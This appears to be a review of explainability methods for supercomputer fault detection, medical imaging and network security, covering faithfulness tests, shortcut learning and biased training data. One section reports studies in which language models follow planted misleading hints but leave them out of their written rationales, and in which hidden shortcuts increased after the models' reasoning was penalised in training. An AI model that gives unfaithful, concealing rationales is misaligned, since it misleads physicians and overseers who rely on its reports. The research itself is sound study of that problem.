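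Prodigy's headline accuracy of 88 percent on real faults comes from only two runs of a physics program. Both ran 10 to 30 percent more slowly than usual, apparently because of trouble in the file system. Each run used four nodes, and Prodigy flagged seven of the eight. The test included no healthy nodes, so it provides no false-alarm rate. If future healthy runs resembled the training runs, a threshold at the 99th percentile would flag about 1 percent of them, or roughly 15 nodes if all of Eclipse were healthy.

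An autoencoder of this kind detects only that a node is unusual, not the specific fault, such as a memory leak or a slow disk. Its counterfactual explanation therefore shows what would make the node look ordinary, and the engineer has to identify the fault.

### Predicting Linux failures

Dória and Campos (2026), in *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability*, combine several kinds of explanation. They used a public dataset in which researchers had injected faults into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and recorded 371 metrics every second. The alarm sounds when a weighted average of the metrics' deviations from healthy behaviour stays high for five seconds. Separate calculations then provide the following:

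- Fingerprints are the weights of a simple model trained to tell two types of failure apart. They show, for example, that a frozen system uses up the kernel's memory, while a memory failure uses up the applications' memory.
- If-then rules come from small decision trees.
- Counterfactual explanations look for the smallest changes that would bring the probability of failure below 0.3, within the range seen in healthy runs.
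- Granger analysis checks whether the past of one part of the system, such as the disk, helps predict another part better than that part's own past does.

None of these explanations describes how the alarm was calculated. The counterfactuals, for instance, explain a simpler stand-in model that is easier to search. They may help an engineer understand the failure, but they can't show whether the alarm depended on an irrelevant metric.

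Rules for three of the five failure types matched no runs when checked against the full set, and no stable rule emerged for crashes. Two to six changes cut the stand-in model's probability by more than 75 percent for frozen systems and kernel failures, but five changes cut it by only 9.6 percent for crashes. The Granger analysis showed the disk reacting to trouble elsewhere in most failure types, which makes it a poor clue to what went wrong. Dória and Campos caution that such a pattern does not establish a cause, since a hidden factor could drive both parts.

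The alarm, developed on a processor-heavy workload, worked well on other workloads. It caught 41 of 45 failures on a disk-heavy workload and 47 of 50 on a memory-heavy one. But the system identified the right type of failure in only 14 of those 41 cases and 22 of those 47, so an engineer who opened the fingerprint or rule for the reported type would usually be reading about the wrong failure.

When the researchers left one type of failure out of training, the system named it correctly in 0 of 42 cases, because a classifier can't give a label it has never seen. Its mistakes were consistent; for example, it labelled every frozen system a memory failure. The classifier would need an option such as "unknown type" to avoid giving engineers confident but wrong explanations.

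### An alert with its reasons attached

*INSIGHT-HPC* (Kadel, Li and Chen, 2026) puts the explanation in the alert itself. The system monitors a cluster of 118 compute nodes. Its first stage uses statistical detectors to find unusual readings, the second takes into account which jobs are running, and the third compares the readings with what physics would predict. For example, the third stage estimates how much power a node should draw given its workload, and checks whether its fans speed up when the air entering it gets hotter. A final classifier combines the evidence into a probability.

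The alert card shows this probability, the level of urgency, the strongest signals, any broken physical rules and the jobs that may be involved. In one test, the researchers added 130 watts to the recorded power draw of an idle node for 240 minutes, and the system raised an alert covering exactly that period. In another case, a node's power draw jumped from 690 to about 915 watts when a job started. The statistical detectors reacted, but the jump was normal for that kind of job and broke no physical rule, so the system raised no alert.

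The card also includes Shapley values for the final classifier. The classifier's inputs are mostly summaries of the earlier checks, so a large Shapley value for one input shows that it mattered but not why the input was high. The broken rules and the job list are more useful to an engineer, who can check them directly. However, the physical rules depend on the available sensors. When Kadel and colleagues ran their system on data from Eclipse, only the statistical stage could run because the data had no power or temperature readings.

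On the home cluster, the system found about 80 percent of 169 test events (140 injected faults and 29 failures that operators had recorded), and 91 percent of its alerts matched one of these events. All the tests used past data, and the classifier worked from summaries of complete episodes, so the results don't show how early in a fault an engineer would receive the card.

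## Whether an explanation reports what the model did

Shapley values, heat maps and counterfactuals all come from running or inspecting the model, but they can still give a poor account of what it computed. A faithful explanation reports what the model did and a plausible one convinces its reader, but neither quality guarantees that the output is right. The combinations that matter most to an operator are these:

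| Output | Explanation | Example | Effect on the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Faithful, plausible | A shadow resembling pneumonia raised the score, and the heat map shows the shadow | The physician may make the same mistake |
| Wrong | Faithful, implausible | A chest tube made the model predict a collapsed lung, and the heat map shows the tube | The physician has good reason to reject the output |
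| Wrong | Unfaithful, plausible | A letter printed on the X-ray raised the pneumonia score, but the heat map shows the lung | The physician gets no warning |
| Right | Faithful, implausible | A memory-leak classifier relied partly on a counter that many leaks don't affect | The engineer fixes this leak and learns that the model may miss others |
| Right | Unfaithful, plausible | A written rationale cites a fever that played no part in the answer | The physician may trust the model too much with the next feverish patient |
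| Right | Unfaithful, implausible | A cloudy lung raised the score, but the heat map shows the shoulder | The physician may reject a correct output |

Operators can judge plausibility by looking at the explanation. To judge faithfulness, someone has to experiment on the model.

### How to test for faithfulness

The most direct test is to remove or replace the inputs an explanation highlights and run the model again. For a heat map, a program blanks out the image's pixels, starting with those brightest on the map, and records how fast the model's score falls. If blanking random pixels lowers the score just as fast, the map has not identified what the model used.

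This test can overstate or understate how much an input matters. A blanked image looks unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone. The test can also miss inputs that substitute for one another. Suppose a model gives pneumonia a score of 0.85 if the patient has a fever, a high white cell count or both, and 0.20 otherwise. For a patient with both, removing either finding leaves the score at 0.85, while removing both lowers it to 0.20. Someone who removed one finding at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

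CoMTE explains a classification by swapping in curves from a healthy run, and the same swap tests the explanation. If it changes the classification, the explanation is a true statement about the model.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced an image classifier's weights, the numbers it learns in training, with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. A map that explains the trained model should then change. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which leave no connection between image and label to learn, and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

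Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map with random weights as with trained ones, as did a method that combines it with Grad-CAM. Some other methods were hard to judge by eye, because the outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation even though the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that many of these maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model. A neat outline of the lungs on an X-ray could therefore look convincing whatever the model had done.

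*CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* calls passing the weight test the minimum requirement. A map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong region.

Researchers can also plant a cause so that they know the right explanation in advance. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical set of X-rays in which every image with a fracture carries the letter R, every other image carries an L, and the network relies only on the letters. A faithful map would highlight the letter. A map that highlighted bones at random would not explain the network's output, but it would sometimes highlight the fracture, so it would score higher than the faithful map on a test of whether maps find fractures.

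Ates and colleagues injected memory leaks into a supercomputer, so they knew what was wrong with the machine. But the classifier could have relied on any metric that changed along with the leak, so the leaks are not planted causes in this sense.

### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

Early evaluations of chest X-ray heat maps mostly measured whether the maps found the disease. In 2021, Arun and colleagues tested eight heat-map methods on collapsed lungs and pneumonia. They concluded that the use of such maps in medical imaging needs more scrutiny, according to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a later study of heat maps for glaucoma.

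In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group of radiologists marked the same images for comparison. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its hit rate (how often its brightest point fell inside the outline) was on average 29.4 percent worse than the comparison group's. The overlap between its highlighted area and the outline was 26.6 percent worse, though it was better than the comparison group's on two findings.

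The network detected medical devices such as tubes very well, with an AUC of 0.969. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.) Yet the heat map's brightest point landed on the device only 35.7 percent of the time. Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the mismatch came from the heat map or from the network, which might have detected devices from something else in the image.

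On the same collection of images, Wienholt and colleagues measured an average hit rate of 37.6 percent for Grad-CAM, compared with 81.4 percent for a radiologist. Saporta and colleagues had combined 30 networks and found that a single network located most findings less well, so the newer result doesn't mean that Grad-CAM had become worse.

Wienholt and colleagues also built a network that cuts the X-ray into 64 squares, scores each one separately and averages the scores, so a map of the scores shows exactly how much each square contributed. Across the ten findings, its AUC was 0.907, against 0.908 for an ordinary network, though it did worse on pneumonia. It also can't combine evidence from distant parts of the image, such as an enlarged heart and fluid in both lungs.

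This network's maps are faithful by design, but they missed the radiologists' outlines about half the time (a hit rate of 48.5 percent). This suggests that hit rates measure plausibility more than faithfulness. Radiologists outline the whole of an enlarged heart, for example, while a network may need only its edges. A low hit rate is still a reason not to use a map to find the disease.

Researchers often don't measure faithfulness. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of 14 studies, found that five evaluated their explanations only by whether they looked plausible.

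### Would a retrained model give the same explanation?

Engineers also use explanations to decide what to change in a system. Lyu, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Consistent Interpretation of AIOps Models*, studied models that predict job failures on a Google cluster and hard drive failures at the storage company Backblaze. They ranked each model's inputs by shuffling the values of one input at a time and measuring how much the model's performance dropped. They then examined three kinds of consistency:

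- Internal consistency means that the ranking stays the same when someone trains the same model again with the same setup.
- External consistency means that different models with similar performance give similar rankings.
- Time consistency means that the ranking from an updated model still fits earlier periods.

Retraining alone changed the rankings. The random choice of training examples usually had the largest effect, followed by the random search for good model settings. When Lyu and colleagues fixed every source of randomness, ten repetitions gave identical rankings. None of the 11 earlier studies they reviewed mentioned fixing them.

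Rankings from better models agreed more closely with one another. Median agreement was 0.81 for the best group of Google models and 0.47 to 0.53 for the weaker groups, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Lyu and colleagues advise interpreting only models with an AUC above 0.75. An engineer who replaces a good model with a weaker one because it is easier to read may therefore get a less reliable explanation.

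Models retrained on the full history, or on the most recent half of it, matched earlier periods best. Two methods that combined many models, each trained on a single period, did worse. On the hard drive data, one of them agreed strongly with only 4 of 18 past months and the other with 1. Because nobody knows the true importance of each input, Lyu and colleagues used an estimate as the standard of comparison, taking the ranking from the best-performing model for each month.

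They illustrate the problem with Lei, a fictional engineer whose daily job sometimes fails. A model ranks the launch of another team's job among the main factors, so Lei asks that team to reschedule. A few days later, before the change takes effect, an updated model no longer ranks the other job as important, and both teams have wasted their time.

Lyu and colleagues recommend recording the random seeds, the starting values that make a random process repeatable. This would let Lei reproduce the ranking, but it would not make the ranking more reliable if it depends on one particular sample. Lei would learn more by retraining the model on ten different samples and checking whether the other job stays near the top. If it does, Lei could move that job for a few days to see whether the failures become rarer.

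Consistency also does not prove that an explanation is faithful. Guided backpropagation gave very consistent maps in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues because the maps hardly depended on the model. Conversely, two rankings can disagree even though each is faithful to its own model. Lyu and colleagues studied rankings for whole models and caution that their results may not apply to explanations of single alerts.

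### Do language models give their real reasons?

Researchers can easily test a language model's written rationale by adding a misleading hint to a question, then checking whether the answer follows the hint and whether the rationale mentions it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models this way on 100 medical exam questions. When a hint named a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option 74 to 85 percent of the time. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude 4.1 Opus mentioned it in about half of the cases.

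Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, planted either invented medical evidence for a wrong option or a bare claim that the option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21 percent of the time after the invented evidence and 49 percent after the bare claim. A bare claim attributed to an authority raised the share of planted answers by 71 percentage points, but one attributed to the patient raised it by only 4. A colleague's old misdiagnosis, copied from one hospital note to the next, could have the same effect as the authority's claim.

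Many models write a reasoning trace before the response the user sees. Linzmayer and Elhadad found that 81 to 98 percent of traces mentioned the planted sentence, depending on the model and the type of sentence, but only 7 to 90 percent of responses did. GPT-5.4 left the bare claim out of 87 percent of its responses, and it had chosen the planted answer in 61 percent of those.

A trace can carry the influence of the planted sentence without ever mentioning it. The researchers took 40 such traces from a smaller model and cut them off at various points. They then attached the first part of each to a copy of the question without the planted sentence and had the model finish the answer. The longer the part they kept, the more often the model chose the planted answer.

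A second language model, told what to look for, caught 78 percent of the misled answers and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others when it read an open model's full traces. It caught at most 32 percent when it read only the responses. Companies with the most advanced models withhold the full traces, so physicians usually see only the less revealing text.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed medical facts in the questions they gave to models. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents mountain sickness, a small model's reasoning still discussed the acute kind. Across a set of mostly small, open models, 72.9 percent of such edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant part of the reasoning. Reasoning that discusses the wrong illness is a poor account of the patient's case, even though keeping the answer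 was usually reasonable. Two clinicians found the original answer still defensible in 98.5 percent of the edited questions they checked.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) took exam questions that six models had answered and removed the clinical concepts the models had cited, one at a time. The answer changed only 23.3 percent of the time, and less often when the original answer was right. Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But the explanations may still be faithful, because several findings often support a correct diagnosis and removing one may not change it, as in the example of fever and white cell count. Experiments with planted hints give stronger evidence of unfaithfulness because the researchers know what changed the answer.

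The problem also occurs outside medicine. Linzmayer and Elhadad cite work from 2025 in which the rate at which reasoning models disclosed a hint was often below 20 percent. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that the share of shortcuts a model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent after a training penalty was accidentally applied to its written reasoning. In production computing, an incident ticket that names a suspected cause might mislead a model much as a bare claim does, but none of these studies tested that.

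### Checking the evidence instead

An unfaithful rationale can still point to useful evidence. If it mentions a high lactate level, the physician can look up the laboratory result, which is informative about the patient even if the model didn't use it. If it names a software release as the cause of a problem, the engineer can check whether memory use began to climb after the release. Bolla and colleagues recommend treating such explanations as hypotheses about the model's reasoning, and an operator can also treat them as hypotheses about the patient or the machine.

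The operator should also look for evidence missing from the rationale, especially evidence against the answer. A physician could confirm every finding in a rationale without learning that the model had taken its answer from an old misdiagnosis in the patient's notes.

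## Finding spurious features and biased training data

Checking the evidence behind one output helps with one patient or one machine. It doesn't show whether the model learned something wrong from its training data, which could affect thousands of outputs. Four faults of this kind are easy to confuse:

- A spurious feature, or shortcut, is an input that predicts the label in the training data for a reason that doesn't hold in use. A hospital's marker on an X-ray predicts pneumonia if that hospital has more pneumonia patients.
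- Confounding by treatment occurs when the care that patients received changed the outcome the model learns to predict. A dangerous condition can then look harmless because doctors treat it well.
- A label can measure the wrong thing, such as the cost of care instead of the need for it.
- The data can leave out a group of patients, machines or attacks, so the model has nothing to learn from when it meets one.

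Spurious features can come from the way people collected the data or from the world itself. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with a model that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. If only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature, better sampling removes the problem. But waterbirds spend more time near water, so a model can learn to recognise the background even from a representative sample.

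### Hospital markers on pneumonia X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2 percent of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 percent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 percent in Indiana. A neural network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

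Mount Sinai supplied more than 90% of the pneumonia images in the combined Mount Sinai and NIH data, so the hospital alone predicted pneumonia well. A model that ignored the image and scored each X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861. When the researchers tested the network on each hospital separately, where recognising the hospital cannot help, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Anyone who knows where each image came from can run this check without an explanation of the network's output or any outside data.

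A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9 percent of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. The study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, includes heat maps for this network that highlight the metal token technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have removed the shortcut, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty. Since the maps were made for the hospital network, they show which clues were available but not which ones the network that diagnosed pneumonia used.

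Zech and colleagues got better evidence of that by building training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5 percent, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

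A network could perfectly separate Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from those taken in its emergency department, where pneumonia was less common. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with their colours inverted, which nobody had noticed until the researchers looked through the images themselves. The test in Indiana had revealed the general problem, and the heat maps pointed to only one of several possible causes.

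### COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the pandemic, many groups trained models to detect COVID-19 using positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a model of this kind. Its 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from other websites, and its negative images came from NIH. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the model lost half its predictive performance.

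The drop remained even when the researchers counted an image from Valencia as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Without this restriction, the drop could have been due to a difference in the images, since those in papers probably showed unusually clear signs of the disease, while some infected patients in Valencia may have had no visible signs. Simpler models did no better.

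Heat maps then suggested what the model was using. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left and right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks to redraw negative X-rays to look positive, and positive ones to look negative. The lungs became cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but markers also appeared and disappeared.

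To confirm the suspicion, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. In 1,000 trials, swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

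The outside test revealed a problem, the explanations suggested its cause, and the swaps confirmed it. But an outside test can miss shortcuts that also work on the outside data. In both datasets, networks could tell a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front. If infection is more common among men in both datasets, a model can gain accuracy by recognising men and still pass the test.

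According to Imaging Technology News, at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though it is unclear whether anyone used it for patient care. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, partly because doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a US research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs. But another system in the project learned rules that people could read, and one rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk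 of dying.

Pneumonia patients with a history of asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because they usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could send asthma patients home without the treatment that had protected them.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, for instance by removing the asthma input, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed, such as one for pregnant women, who might also have received especially intensive care. They chose logistic regression instead, because they could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

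In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with a few paired terms on data from the same project. It had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. A doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. If the term is deleted, the model treats asthma as harmless. If it is redrawn, the data can't show how much to raise the risk, since few asthmatics went without prompt care. Caruana (2017) notes in *Transparent ML* that collecting the right data would be unethical.

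In this case, an explanation did reveal the fault, because a readable rule contradicted what doctors knew. A test at another hospital might easily have missed it, because the pattern would have made the predictions more accurate if asthmatics there also received prompt care. In the slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the original model correct for an insurer, who needs to know how many patients will die under the usual care. The model is wrong only for someone deciding whether to provide that care.

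### When the label measures the wrong thing

US health systems apply commercial algorithms to millions of people to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a typical one. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, and the health system spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that correcting the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

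The investigators found this by comparing the scores with measures of illness, not by explaining the algorithm. A faithful explanation could have been reassuring. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one received $10,000 of care last year and the other received $6,000 because appointments were hard to get. An explanation might show that past spending raised the first patient's score, which is a good reason to predict higher spending next year.

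More testing of the predictions against actual costs would not have helped either. A plain statement that the score predicted cost would have been a better clue than an explanation of how the algorithm calculated the score. Someone would still have had to ask whether cost was a fair measure of need for every group.

### A shortcut in network traffic

The best-documented case from computing is in network security. *In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes models trained to detect brute-force attacks, in which a program tries one password after another. The researchers used more than 40 small computers across the University of California, Santa Barbara campus. Some sent ordinary requests to a server and others attacked it, so the researchers knew the correct label for every connection. Their platform, netUnicorn, made it easy to change the experiment and collect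 new data.

All four models had a perfect F1 score of 1.0 on the campus data, but scored only 0.56 to 0.66 on traffic between machines at three cloud companies. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks that the model catches.

To find out why, the researchers used Trustee, a tool that extracts a decision tree from a model. The basic method is to train the tree as a readable stand-in:

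1. Run the model on many connections and record its verdicts.
2. Train a decision tree to reproduce those verdicts, instead of the correct labels.
3. Check how often the tree and the model agree, which is the tree's fidelity.
4. Keep the tree small enough for a person to read.

The first question in the tree usually shows which input best separates the model's outputs. It doesn't prove that the model uses that input, because if two inputs always change together, either one would separate the outputs equally well.

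For all four models, the first question was whether a packet's time-to-live value was 63 or less. Time to live is a counter that each router lowers by one, so that lost packets don't circulate forever. This question put 83 percent of the connections, all or nearly all of them harmless, in one group. The other group held the remaining 17 percent, including attacks that made up 16 percent of all connections. A model could therefore be right about 99 percent of the time using this value alone.

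Beltiukov and colleagues then examined their data collection and found that nearly all the computers that sent harmless traffic had the same time-to-live value, because the campus network had a simple layout. Outside that network, the models misclassified harmless connections with other values as attacks. LIME and SHAP also ranked time to live first for each of 100 randomly chosen connections, but the researchers did not consider this sufficient proof that the models relied on a shortcut.

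The researchers collected new data from a more varied mix of machines. This removed the first shortcut, but the scores on cloud traffic rose only to between 0.61 and 0.78. The new trees began with the TCP window size, which is how much data the server is ready to accept at the start of a connection. An attack can affect this number by overloading the server, but the link should be weak, so the researchers treated the window size as a second shortcut.

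For the third round, the researchers changed the attack program to open a new connection for every password, and they increased the amount and variety of harmless traffic. The scores on cloud traffic rose to between 0.92 and 0.95. The tree now split first on the average size of the data segments, which picked out only about half of the attacks, so no single input was enough to identify most of them.

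As with the COVID-19 models, these models first failed an outside test, and the researchers then used the explanation to find a cause. Doubling the first dataset without changing how it was collected did not help, and scores on cloud traffic stayed between 0.51 and 0.57. Dropping the time-to-live input raised one neural network's score from 0.66 to 0.87 but lowered another model's from 0.61 to 0.55. The third round changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing the window-size shortcut. The researchers generated all the traffic themselves, and nobody was using these models to defend a live service.

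The tree could not reveal what was missing from the data. It was trained on a model's predictions for attacks from a single program, Patator, so it contained no information about attacks from other programs. Finding the gap required a test with another program, Hydra, on which the average score fell to about 0.85 because the models missed more attacks. Training on both programs raised the score to about 0.93.

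### Auditing the data without explaining a model

Two audits from 2026 looked for shortcuts in the data themselves. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, examined 3.6 million connections from a dataset for training models to detect attacks on internet-connected devices. In six of the seven attack categories, a single machine had sent 99.5 percent of the attack traffic. The dataset's creators had also recorded each kind of attack in a separate period, so the date could reveal the label.

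Roy and Minu then trained models with and without the suspicious inputs. They scored each model by averaging its F1 scores for attacks and for harmless traffic, as a percentage. For one model, adding timestamps to 55 measures of traffic behaviour raised the score from 92.6 to 99.3. The test used recording sessions left out of training, but these came from the same periods as the training data, so the timestamps still helped the model distinguish attacks from harmless traffic.

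Removing the machines' addresses, by contrast, hardly changed the score (88.4 to 88.1), even though almost every attack came from one machine. The model may not have used the addresses much, or other inputs may have carried the same information. Also removing port numbers and application details raised the score to 92.6, but this gain was smaller than the variation among the three runs, so it could be due to chance. Only an experiment on the model can show whether it depends on a shortcut that an audit has found.

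Removing inputs can also lower detection rates. The models' detection rate for DNS beaconing, in which an infected device quietly contacts its controller, fell from 27.8 percent to zero without the extra context. The earlier detections may have reflected a real ability or been another product of the shortcuts.

Roy and Minu also measured the effect of dividing connections at random instead of keeping each recording session together. Random division puts connections from the same session in both the training and the test data, which inflated the attack detection rate by up to 14 percentage points.

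Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, automated part of the search for encrypted traffic and applied it to 19 public datasets. Their tool, BiasSeeker, measures how strongly each field in a packet is associated with the label:

AMI = (*I* − *E*) / (max(*H*₁, *H*₂) − *E*)

Here *I* is how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label, *E* is the average *I* when field values and labels are paired at random, and *H*₁ and *H*₂ are the uncertainty in the field and in the label. The result is about 0 if the association is no stronger than chance and 1 if the field and the label determine each other.

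An expert then sorts the highest-scoring fields into three groups. Some leak the label because of how people collected or labelled the data. Others are absolute values that identify a particular machine or session, and converting them to relative values may be enough to fix the problem. The rest reflect the network environment and may not mean the same thing on another network. This sorting requires an expert because useful fields would also be strongly associated with the label.

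Wang and colleagues argue that every shortcut must show some association with the label. This is true of a shortcut based on a single field, but fields used in combination may each show none. Suppose traffic is malicious exactly when two yes-or-no fields match, and each field is yes half the time in both malicious and benign traffic. Neither field alone is associated with the label, but a model that uses both can classify all the traffic correctly.

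Medical researchers have developed similar checks. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut in COVID-19 X-ray collections. If a network can tell positive images from negative ones, the collection contains that shortcut. Failure to separate them rules out only that shortcut, so the collection may still contain others. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated.

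### From a suspicion to a test

These cases suggest a procedure for using explanations to find a spurious feature:

1. Explain many outputs, including mistakes, and look for an input that keeps appearing. A single odd heat map may be a fault of the method that drew it.
2. Form a hypothesis about why this input predicted the label in the training data and why it would not do so in use. This requires knowing how people collected the data.
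3. Change only that input and run the model again. Make random changes of the same size for comparison, as DeGrave and colleagues did.
4. If the model depends on the input, collect better data, remove the input or edit the model, and retrain if necessary.
5. Test the new model on data from elsewhere, and then explain it again. The second shortcut in the netUnicorn case became visible only after the first was gone.

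If changing the input doesn't change the model's output, the explanation may be wrong, or another input may be giving the model similar information, as a high white cell count can when a patient has a fever.

Removing a known shortcut can improve a medical model too. Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a model to give the same result regardless of the direction of the X-ray beam. It did better on data from outside hospitals than a standard model or earlier methods of handling such confounders.

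The outside data must break the link between the shortcut and the label. Suppose half the patients at each of two hospitals are men, and the disease affects 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women. A model that recognises only sex and labels every man ill and every woman healthy will be right 60 percent of the time at both hospitals. This stable accuracy can falsely reassure the tester. Testing men and women separately exposes the shortcut, because the model can't tell sick patients from healthy ones of the same sex, and its AUC within each group is 0.5.

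### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The procedure begins when someone notices an odd input, which is much easier if they already know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much this knowledge matters in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the same feature to other images made it choose that class more than 85 percent of the time. A sound model did so less than 10 percent of the time.

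When an image contained the tag, heat maps of the faulty models usually highlighted it. The maps were much less useful for the blur, which has no clear outline. Maps of sound models also tended to highlight the tag, even though those models hardly used it. A highlighted marker is therefore a reason to test the model, but it doesn't prove that the model is faulty.

The fault is harder to find from images without the tag, and someone who doesn't suspect a tag has no reason to choose images that contain one. For hand images without the tag, three of the four heat-map methods gave maps that were only weakly similar between the faulty and sound models (0.35 to 0.39, where 1 means identical). An engineer who has only the faulty model can't make this comparison, and nothing in the maps would indicate that a tag was the cause.

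The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for a faulty model was 4 without explanations. With each of the three kinds of explanation, it was 3 among people who had not been told about possible spurious signals, which suggests doubt but not rejection. One kind, which listed the most influential training images, also lowered the rating of sound models to 3, so it may just have made people more cautious in general.

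Among people the researchers had warned, only those who used TCAV rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user defines in advance, such as a hospital tag, so users can confirm a suspicion with it but can't discover a concept nobody has thought of.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all kinds of explanation by how well they reveal unknown shortcuts, and concludes, more optimistically, that some may be effective. Even so, a trace of a shortcut in an explanation helps only if a person can recognise it.

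Some shortcuts may have no visible location in an image. Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, but the researchers could not trace this ability to any particular part of the image. A diagnostic model could therefore use this information while its heat map looked normal. A model that can recognise race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose disease. Finding out whether it does requires comparing the model's mistakes across groups of patients, much as Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same score.

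### Who can do this work

Most of these investigations needed far more than one explanation. DeGrave and colleagues needed four collections of X-rays, and each of the networks that redrew the X-rays took about a week of computing to train. Beltiukov and colleagues needed control of the network that produced their data. Obermeyer and colleagues needed the scores and health records of many patients, because they could not tell from a single record that one group was sicker than another at the same score.

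The asthma rule is the clearest exception. A physician who sees that asthma lowered one patient's predicted risk can recognise the mistake without any other data and ignore the prediction. Whoever maintains the model is responsible for correcting it for later patients.

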